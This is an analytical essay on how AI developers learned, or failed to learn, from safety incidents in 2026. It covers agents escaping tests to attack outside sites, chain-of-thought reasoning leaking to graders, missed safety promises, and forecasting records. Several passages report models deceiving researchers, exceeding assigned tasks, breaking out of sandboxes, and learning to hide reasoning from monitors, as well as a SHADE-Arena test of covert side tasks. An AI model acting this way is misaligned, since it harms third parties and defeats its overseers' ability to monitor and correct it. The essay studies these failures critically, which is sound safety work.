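Outsiders made many of the later discoveries about OpenAI's agents. On 28 July the company wrote that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, though it mentioned some smaller cases. In September independent researchers reported that its agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis and, in May, had attacked RubyGems, a public library of shared software. In October the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own records and found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and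 tried unsuccessfully to exploit one of its tools. The research group Transluce found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It suspected OpenAI's agents but could not confirm that they were responsible.

The events in these reports with known dates all came before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. They happened in May and June, except for the false murder tip of 18 July. The reports show that OpenAI's first review was incomplete, as Anthropic's was, but not that OpenAI repeated its mistakes after the warning. Judging whether its new controls work would require evidence from tests and training runs since August, and there is little of that evidence here.

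OpenAI did slow down, although doing so was expensive and it was racing its rivals. In August it said it had paused training for two weeks and introduced controls that would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It later announced another pause, the day after it disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

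OpenAI was less clear about what had prompted the new safeguards. It told reporters on 18 August that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to both the incident and the abilities of the coming model. These statements could both be true if the work had begun before the incident and then expanded. But if OpenAI is this ambiguous about learning from its own accident, it may be just as ambiguous about learning from a rival's, so its public explanations are weak evidence of what changed its mind.

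### Quick learning or late looking

Developers' behaviour that summer can be judged favourably or unfavourably. The favourable judgment rests on how one company responded to a rival's accident. It heard about the accident on a Tuesday, began searching its own records that Thursday, and had found three incidents by Friday. It stopped its tests, warned the contractor both companies used, and published within ten days. Few organisations in the earlier cases did anything comparable.

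The speed of the search also supports the harsher judgment. If Anthropic could find the incidents in a day, it could have found the earliest of the three in April. It already had the transcripts, and the only new information on 21 July was somebody else's report of an accident. Katie Moussouris, who runs a firm that helps companies manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised the developers hadn't anticipated such incidents or monitored their models in real time. In *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026), experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

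Those comments came after the incidents, when the danger was obvious. Before July, a developer had many possible failures to worry about and no public example of a model breaking out of a test to attack an outside party. Searching is also easier for someone who knows what to look for, and even then Anthropic's first search missed a case. These are fair reasons for not running this particular search in April, but weaker reasons for not checking whether a supposedly sealed test was sealed, since that requires no knowledge of anyone else's accidents.

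The evidence from before 21 July fits neglect better than resistance. No developer is known to have examined a similar accident elsewhere and dismissed it, because hardly any such accidents had become public. After that date, only Anthropic is known to have found incidents by searching its records in response to a rival's disclosure. Google learned of its cases from Irregular, and OpenAI learned of several from outsiders. Anthropic's claim that its incidents were different was the clearest example of distancing, but the company also searched thoroughly and withdrew the most important part of the claim within six weeks.

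The delay also harmed other companies. A Claude model used an open connection in one of Irregular's tests in January, and Gemini did the same in May. If somebody at Anthropic or Irregular had read the January transcript at the time and checked Irregular's other tests, Gemini would probably never have reached the three companies it broke into.

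## Accidental training on models' written reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Before the summer of 2026, developers had few escaped tests to learn from. Anthropic had a longer record of another mistake, which was scoring models during training with their private reasoning in view. The company tries to avoid this, but it happened repeatedly, and more than once Anthropic believed it had removed the causes and then found others. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed the same mistake. A developer's own past errors are also a reference class, and it can't dismiss them on the grounds that they happened at a company that works differently.

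### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers search it, usually with another model's help, for signs of misbehaviour that are not visible in the answer alone. A model might write, for example, that it can't solve a programming task and will rig the tests instead. OpenAI considers such reasoning generally easy to monitor today, but warns that monitoring will become less reliable if models learn to reshape or obscure it.

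Training can accidentally teach models to do this. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task (each attempt is an *episode*), a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader can see the model's reasoning and lowers the score for planning to rig the tests, the model can avoid the penalty next time by solving the task honestly or by rigging the tests without writing the plan down. If the grader doesn't detect the rigging itself, it will reward both.

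Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6, written in February 2026, expressed "little confidence" that any leading model describes its reasoning completely and accurately. The report relied on a narrower claim, that a model can't do much step-by-step planning about something without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Training on that reasoning weakens the claim, but Anthropic's safety argument also had other support.

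### Anthropic's repeated errors

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had "continued" its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The practice was fairly new. Two months later, in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic acknowledged that its training for some earlier models could have directly penalised unwanted content in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4 was one of these models, apparently because the company had not yet made avoiding such training a clear priority.

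The Opus 4.6 card also disclosed that, because of a technical error, scoring had taken the model's reasoning into account in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, most of them late in training. In all of these episodes, a simulated user had asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The share was tiny, but a grader is more likely to object to a model's reasoning about such topics than about arithmetic.

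Shortly afterwards, Anthropic wrote in the *Sabotage Risk Report* that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to "appear in any particular way". The same paragraph cites the system card section that disclosed the error. The writers may have thought the error too small to mention, or they may have been describing what the company intended.

The assurance was wrong for a bigger reason, which Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed on 7 April 2026. A second technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected on-screen computer tasks, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Some of this exposure may have been harmless, because a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet is correct doesn't use the reasoning. But some of the reasoning reached *preference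 models*, which rate how good a response is, and Anthropic accepted that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning.

The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it was already there when Anthropic gave its assurance in February. In April the company repeated that it did not train models that way, but added the word "generally".

Anthropic later found more leaks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the estimates that the company published in August.

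| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures are lower bounds. The figure for Mythos Preview is below April's 8 percent, possibly because it counts only episodes that were later used in training. The figure for Opus 4.6 is at least 20 times the share Anthropic disclosed in February. The company acknowledged that it had believed "almost all sources" of leakage were gone, but then found others.

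### How OpenAI found its own error

OpenAI's disclosure concerned several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which then published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and found the error by running it on past training runs. A grader that could see the reasoning had scored at most 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes.

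Redwood Research explains how OpenAI found the error but not why OpenAI looked for it. OpenAI published about a month after Anthropic's April disclosure, so it may have been responding to its rival. But it could also have planned the detector earlier, or built it after an error of its own. The order of events isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. The motive is clearer for the break-ins, because Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its own search.

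### Whether monitoring still worked

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done much damage. It found no easily measured difference between the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. A measure of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning to detect its behaviour also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again saw no effect on this measure. It also ran experiments in which graders put pressure on various features of the reasoning. The features did not change substantially, although all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

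Redwood Research mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would have felt on learning of the error. Its remaining doubt was about things a model seldom writes. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in one affected episode in a thousand, and the grader penalises only those episodes. Average scores would barely move, and the reasoning would look normal on other subjects, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire. OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule this out. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 percent of the time anyway, which would hide a 1 percent change caused by seeing the reasoning.

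Redwood Research put the chance that the error had suppressed such admissions at about 3 percent. It worried that OpenAI's training is so large that even a tiny affected share could exceed the training in almost all published experiments on the subject. But its review overstated that share tenfold, giving 150 episodes in a million when one in a thousand of 1.5 percent is 15. The worry is therefore weaker than it looks, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much without knowing the size of the training run, which the company keeps secret.

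The review also depends on trust in OpenAI. OpenAI's staff answered Redwood Research's most important questions by adding to the post, but made some claims without sharing the evidence. Redwood Research said the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of presenting evidence selectively.

Anthropic's larger leak probably did more harm. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time when it wrote long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. It was also much more capable than those models, which could explain part of the increase. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the leak had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed the leak had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview.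 OpenAI's reassuring results came from a leak several times smaller, so they are weak evidence about Mythos Preview.

Fixing the grader doesn't undo the damage either, because developers train new models on reasoning written by older ones. Anthropic started training Opus 4.6 largely on transcripts from Opus 4.5, and earlier models in this sequence had been under some pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research thinks effects passed on this way could matter more than OpenAI's small leak.

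### Inadequate processes and the April freeze

Redwood Research's main criticism, first of Anthropic and then of OpenAI, was that the repeated errors showed inadequate processes. Safety assessments assume that training went according to plan, so they become untrustworthy if a company can't be confident that it did. Redwood Research expects such errors to become more likely as AI does more of the development work, and more dangerous as models become more capable. Anthropic had conceded much of this in April, when it wrote that its errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

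Some of the errors were much easier to catch than others. Reading exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes would almost certainly have revealed the leak in Mythos Preview, which affected 8 percent of episodes. The same check would have had only an 18 percent chance of finding the error in Opus 4.6, which affected 0.2 percent, though checking 1,000 episodes would have raised that to 86 percent. The first technical error affected under 0.01 percent of episodes, so the smaller check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it. The criticism is therefore fair for Mythos Preview but harsh for the first technical error.

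In April, Anthropic responded by freezing all changes to its production training *environments* (the tasks and scoring code that models train on) for roughly a month. It had traced the leak to several misconfigurations, and while looking for them it found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. It rebuilt the system so that every environment has to follow an agreed specification, and it required staff to re-certify each repaired environment before using it again. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and scoring that models could cheat. That figure covers every kind of fault, so it doesn't show how many environments had exposed the reasoning.

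Anthropic explained that it had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors had also flagged some of the flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the environments stayed in training. Each dismissal may have seemed sensible. If nine warnings in ten are false, a reviewer who dismisses them all is right 90 percent of the time but misses every real fault. Anthropic did not say how many of its warnings were false. It has been tightening the criteria for dismissing them.

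### Forecasting the next leak

After each error, the inside view was encouraging because Anthropic knew what had gone wrong and could fix it. The students who missed their deadlines reasoned similarly when they blamed something specific to one assignment. On the outside view, the relevant evidence is how often the company found another leak after it thought it had fixed the problem.

That had happened three times by August. Anthropic described a settled practice in December 2025 and then found the first technical error. It gave its assurance in February and then disclosed the 8 percent error. It later thought almost all the leaks were gone, then found more.

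A formula called the *rule of succession* turns such a short record into a forecast. It treats the forecaster's starting opinion as a few imaginary past cases and adds real cases as they arrive. Someone with no opinion starts with two imaginary cases, one of which went wrong, while someone confident in Anthropic might start with ten, of which one went wrong.

| Latest error known | Chance of finding another leak, starting with no opinion | Chance of finding another leak, starting confident |
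|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 10% |
| First technical error in Opus 4.6 | 67% | 18% |
| The 8 percent error | 75% | 25% |
| Further leaks disclosed in August | 80% | 31% |

With so few cases, each forecaster's starting opinion affects the estimate more than the record does, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The cases also aren't independent, since the 8 percent error was already present in Opus 4.6 when Anthropic disclosed the first case. But even the confident forecaster should have roughly tripled the estimate by August, and neither forecaster could have justified saying that the problem would not recur.

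Forecasters should then adjust for the details of each case. After Opus 4, Anthropic could reasonably have forecast that another leak was unlikely, because it had adopted a clear rule where it previously lacked one, and that change was relevant to the cause. The first technical error showed that software could break the rule without anyone intending it. From then on, the company should have expected more leaks until somebody had searched for them thoroughly. After the 8 percent error, the freeze was the best reason yet to lower the estimate, because it changed the system that had caused the leaks. The August figures don't show whether the freeze worked, because they don't separate training before it from training after it.

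The absence of visible problems would have been poor evidence at every stage, because a model that has learned to leave something out of its reasoning gives no sign of it. By contrast, Anthropic noticed in February that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and it discarded three days of training to remove the habit.

A forecaster could also use a wider reference class of protections that Anthropic wrongly believed were working. thezvi describes two other cases from the August report. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of training had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and this was not the first time such transcripts had got in. Traffic from an outside contractor also ran for almost a year, over about 133 million exchanges, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic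 found no evidence of misuse, but worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Neither case helps much in predicting whether reasoning will leak again, but both are reasons not to assume that a protection works just because nobody has reported a fault.

METR reasoned this way before the 8 percent error became public. Anthropic had privately told it about flaws in the SHADE-Arena experiments for Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in early March, METR wrote that these flaws slightly raised its expectation of uncaught problems in the company's other experiments. It also recommended trying to defeat the process that scans training environments. The review did not mention exposed reasoning, so Anthropic's record helped METR expect further errors but not predict the next one.

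For a company with many environments, "no leak at all" may be the wrong thing to forecast, because small chances of a mistake in each one add up, like the mishaps that delay a project. The size of the leak matters more. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to keep it below 0.1 percent of episodes. People can check that forecast and compare it with the company's record. The smallest of the five shares that Anthropic estimated in August was twice the target. The new controls are a reason to expect better, but Anthropic will also need a more complete count, because a lower bound can show that it missed the target but not that it met it.

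## Dated safety promises by AI developers and what became of them

Anthropic's target for exposed reasoning is a promise about how well a safeguard will work, but developers also promise to finish safety work by certain dates. Overruns in other industries are a reason to doubt those dates, and AI developers now also have a small record of meeting or missing their own.

### Choosing the promises

The reference class is public promises by frontier developers to complete a specific piece of safety work by a given date, or before a specific step such as training a certain kind of model.

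The rule leaves out some well-known cases. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model in 2025, but cites no promise to publish it by a certain time. Obsolete also reports that an independent trust was due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024 and appeared to have missed the date. The rule excludes this case because it concerned the company's governance rather than safety work.

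The largest set of dated promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026, including Anthropic. If their count is complete, at least four of the sixteen still had none a year after the deadline. But the total doesn't show which companies met the deadline, and some of the sixteen don't train frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their promises hardly required a forecast. The table therefore omits the Seoul promises.

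It lists twelve promises that fit the rule, and there are surely others. Four come from the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic (2023) set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a web page where Anthropic announces updates show what happened to most of these. Seven are goals that Anthropic set in 2026 and graded itself, in *Previous goals* (2026). The last is from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports what happened to it.

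Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In the 2023 version, an ASL-3 model was one that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

| Promise | Due | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: define tests for ASL-4 | Before first training an ASL-3 model | Dropped in March 2025 | Anthropic's changelog |
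| Anthropic, 2023: have ASL-3 protections ready | Before releasing a model that needs them | Changed, then met in May 2025 | Anthropic's changelog |
| Anthropic, 2023: have protections for higher levels ready, or pause | Before training or releasing models at those levels | Dropped in February 2026 | Williams and Freund |
| Anthropic, 2023: test for dangerous abilities | Every three months | Three days late in 2024 | Anthropic's updates |
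| OpenAI, 2023: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | Open, but OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 | OpenAI; Kahn |
| Anthropic, 2026: write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Kept, on 29 March | Anthropic's archive |
| Anthropic, 2026: choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Kept, announced on 2 April | Anthropic's archive |
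| Anthropic, 2026: list the parts and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Changed to 30 September, then mostly met | Anthropic's archive |
| Anthropic, 2026: publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Kept, or up to a week late | Anthropic's archive |
| Anthropic, 2026: build a prototype that can show which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Kept | Anthropic's archive |
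| Anthropic, 2026: check training data and alignment more systematically | 1 October 2026 | Dropped on 19 October, partly done | Anthropic's archive |
| Anthropic, 2026: get better than outside testers at defeating its own weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Kept early, on 6 October | Anthropic's archive |

Anthropic kept five of its 11 promises as written (45 percent), was late with one, changed two before meeting them and dropped three. Counting the changed promises as kept would raise that share to 64 percent, and counting the policy proposals as late would lower it to 36 percent. OpenAI's goal is still open and is not included in these figures.

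### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges in four years. Jan Leike, who led it with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave the target date as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and acknowledged that it might fail. It gave three inside-view reasons for optimism: preliminary experiments had shown promise, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems in existing models. OpenAI did not mention how long comparable scientific problems had taken or how often research teams solve them on schedule.

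The company also pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years. The pledge isn't in the table because it was for resources, not finished work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never received close to a fifth, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI can therefore still say that the pledge isn't due. It could also count other teams' work towards the pledge, since it had said it expected many teams to contribute.

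Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than eleven months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet the goal itself. Its standard for success is demanding and includes evidence that convinces other researchers in machine learning and safety. In September 2026 OpenAI's researchers were still catching a new model trying to deceive them, so success by July 2027 looks very unlikely. If we count the goal as dropped, developers kept 5 of 12 promises as written instead of 5 of 11.

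### Anthropic's later safety levels

Anthropic's 2023 policy described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 for later, because nobody had built ASL-4 models. To avoid being caught unprepared, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining in the changelog that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

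Obsolete considered this a broken promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define thresholds for ASL-4. But Anthropic had also promised detailed tests for warning signs, and the current policy didn't contain them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* offers a better defence. It explains that Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections and was using them as a precaution. If the model was below ASL-3, the promise didn't apply to its release. Anthropic also concluded before the release that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 protections, so it had done part of what the promise was meant to ensure.

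Anthropic kept its promise to have ASL-3 protections ready, but it loosened the security standard eight days before the release. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones under a state's control, and Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people misusing a model, and that they were more likely to get round its filters than to steal it. That argument is relevant to the risk, but it doesn't depend on events in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made the change long before it had to meet the standard.

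The largest change to Anthropic's safety policy came in February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the company's commitment to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version also turned some of the protections for more dangerous models into recommendations for the whole industry, but kept the existing protections in place. Williams and Freund point out that the commitment to pause had always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, but from 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

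### Good reasons for breaking a promise

Anthropic (2026) gave substantial reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest protections alone, and cited the research organisation RAND, which calls its own highest security standard "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

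Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a costly pause. They disliked the change at first but decided that openness about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. However, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

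Anthropic may have been right to change its plan, but that is no reason to expect its next plan to hold. Anyone who relied in 2023 on the promised pause no longer has that protection, whatever the reasons for the change. A base rate for promises should include those that developers had good reason to drop, just as Fox's 40 percent failure rate presumably included curriculum teams that were right to give up.

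Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had recognised from the start that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, and had hoped governments would coordinate by the time those safeguards were needed. The promise therefore depended on a forecast of what governments would do, which Anthropic couldn't control.

A change of plan is more convincing when a developer makes it well before the due date and gives a reason that others can verify. Anthropic retired its goal on training data and alignment 18 days after the due date. As part of the goal, it had checked whether a sample of its training data agreed with the document that describes how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. This would be a good reason if the check could find problems that other reviews miss. Anthropic could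 test this by planting faulty examples in the data and seeing whether the check caught them, but it didn't report doing so.

The delay to the secure research environment is a better example of a justified change. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the work by four and a half months so staff could make more urgent security improvements. In May it also wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, though it had put little effort into physical security. The May forecast seems to have been too pessimistic.

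### How far eleven results can go

The success rate among the eleven settled promises is 45 percent, but even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 77 percent. The sample is far from random, because all eleven promises are Anthropic's, which publishes an archive of its goals and a changelog of its policy. Developers that set more dates also have more chances to miss them, so those with the most recorded failures may simply be those that promise the most. This makes the record almost useless for comparing Anthropic with Google or Meta.

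The number of promises also depends partly on how they are counted. The protections for ASL-3 and for higher levels take up two rows but come from one rule in the 2023 policy. Counting that rule once, as dropped, would give five kept promises out of ten.

The difference between the older and newer promises is clearer. Anthropic kept none of its four promises from 2023 as written, but met five of its seven goals from 2026. If the five successes were distributed at random among the eleven promises, all five would be among the newer seven only about 5 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern became apparent only after the results were known.

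It is still plausible, since the newer goals were due sooner and were often easier. Their first due dates were between six weeks and ten and a half months away, and two of the five successes required only an internal report and a choice of projects. The 2023 promises covered models that didn't exist yet. Anthropic also wrote the newer goals and judged its own results, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

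Anthropic's result on weapons filters is one of the more convincing because the goal had a measurable standard. Anthropic compared its automated attacks with the best submissions from outsiders it had paid to find weaknesses. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Anthropic met the goal nearly three months early, although it had been only moderately confident of success and had warned that research progress is hard to predict.

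Anthropic's confidence was less reliable for the goal it retired, which was about assessing alignment. It had only moderate confidence in the part of the work that used *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, but that part went well. It had high confidence in most of the work, including trying to break its own arguments that its models were safe, where it fell short. One case proves little, but a longer list of goals with stated confidence levels would show how far to trust those levels.

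For now, a forecaster could reasonably expect Anthropic to meet most goals that are narrow and due in less than a year. Any developer's promises about undefined work on future models deserve much less confidence.

### Whose delays developers consider

Anthropic has used its own record to set a new deadline at least once. In 2024, after finishing its tests three days late, it extended the interval between them from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. The change made the promise easier to keep, but it also meant that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer.

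Anthropic drew on experience again in 2026, when it replaced firm commitments with goals it considered difficult but achievable. In October, it published new goals alongside a log of what had happened to the old ones (Anthropic, 2026). It did not visibly use its record to choose particular dates, and it did not estimate from the log how likely it was to meet the new ones. It wrote that it hoped and expected to meet its targets "on time or ahead of schedule", although it had postponed one and retired another.

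Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have cited a rival's missed safety deadline when setting its own. Anthropic's roadmap, for example, doesn't mention Superalignment, a project that might have taught Anthropic that a promise of resources needs an agreed way of counting them. Anthropic may have neglected this evidence, or it may have seen little resemblance between a four-year research programme and a report due in six weeks. It would welcome more outside evidence, since it hopes other developers will publish similar goals that it can "learn from in turn".

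By contrast, Anthropic readily cited its rivals' speed when it dropped its commitment to pause. Rivals' speed is also outside evidence, but it bears on the disadvantage of keeping a promise rather than the chance of finishing the work.

### When the release date gave way

In most of these cases a safety plan changed while the company kept releasing models, but OpenAI twice slowed down in 2026. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of such abilities.

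OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. If the planned release date had not passed by 7 August, the delay lasted at most four weeks.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. During internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, calls it a delay and quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the company has "an extremely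 high bar" for safety and alignment.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer can slow down on its own while competing with others, which weakens the argument that a company can't pause unless its rivals do. But OpenAI may have given up little by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had launched three other models that month and customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that ignores instructions. Holding back a model that was dangerous but a pleasure to use would be a harder test of a developer's restraint.

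OpenAI had also held back a model before the accidents of 2026. In July 2025 it postponed a model whose weights anyone could download, to run more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Waiting was especially valuable because developers can't recall such a model once people have copies.

Days before OpenAI announced a further pause on 18 August, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have had a relevant difference in mind, since the pause followed tests of a particular OpenAI model. Three weeks later, however, Anthropic judged that its own models' behaviour in the summer's break-ins had been misaligned.

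OpenAI slowed down while outsiders were questioning whether it still had the staff to judge such risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. Whatever happened to the team, someone at OpenAI still stopped a launch in September. This is a reason not to treat the end of Superalignment as proof that the work stopped.

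### Deadlines still ahead

Five goals on the roadmap that Anthropic updated in October are still open. The company promised a proposal by 15 December on outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies. By 1 January it aims to have AI monitor its critical development work and investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help. By 15 January it will publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or its reasons for deciding against one. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a strong majority of the security improvements it has listed.

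Based on Anthropic's record with its 2026 goals, a rough starting estimate is that each of its five open goals has a five in seven chance of success. If the outcomes were independent, Anthropic would have only a 19 percent chance of meeting all five. Even at 90 percent each, the chance would be 59 percent. The outcomes probably aren't independent, since one emergency could draw staff away from several goals at once.

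A forecaster should also adjust for the details of each goal. Anthropic can meet the 15 January deadline with either document, so meeting it would be little evidence of its ability to forecast. Of the goals due by January, the monitoring goal is probably the most likely to be missed, because it requires many teams to change how they work.

The result of the monitoring goal could be just as uninformative if nobody decides in advance what counts as meeting it. Anthropic promises only to be "moving toward" full oversight in the goal's title, but in the description it aims for comprehensive records of all its critical development work. Partial progress would satisfy the title but not the description, so forecasters should write down before 1 January which one they will use.

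## Forecasts of AI progress in which past rates misled

In most of the cases so far, forecasters would have done better to give outside evidence more weight. The best argument against doing so comes from forecasts of AI capabilities. Since 2022, some of the world's most accurate forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, partly because they relied on past rates. A developer who says that old records don't apply to AI can point to these errors.

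### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The participants were 80 specialists in these subjects and 89 *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

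The two groups disagreed sharply about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent and the median AI specialist at 12 percent, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. Both sides had outside evidence. Some participants argued that people had a poor record of forecasting advanced AI, and others that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

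By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, though nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. Four of those 38 concerned tests of AI. The table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
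|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better, but they also considered every one of these results unlikely. They gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but that probably greatly overstates the evidence, because it assumes the four results were independent. Language models improving faster than expected could explain all four.

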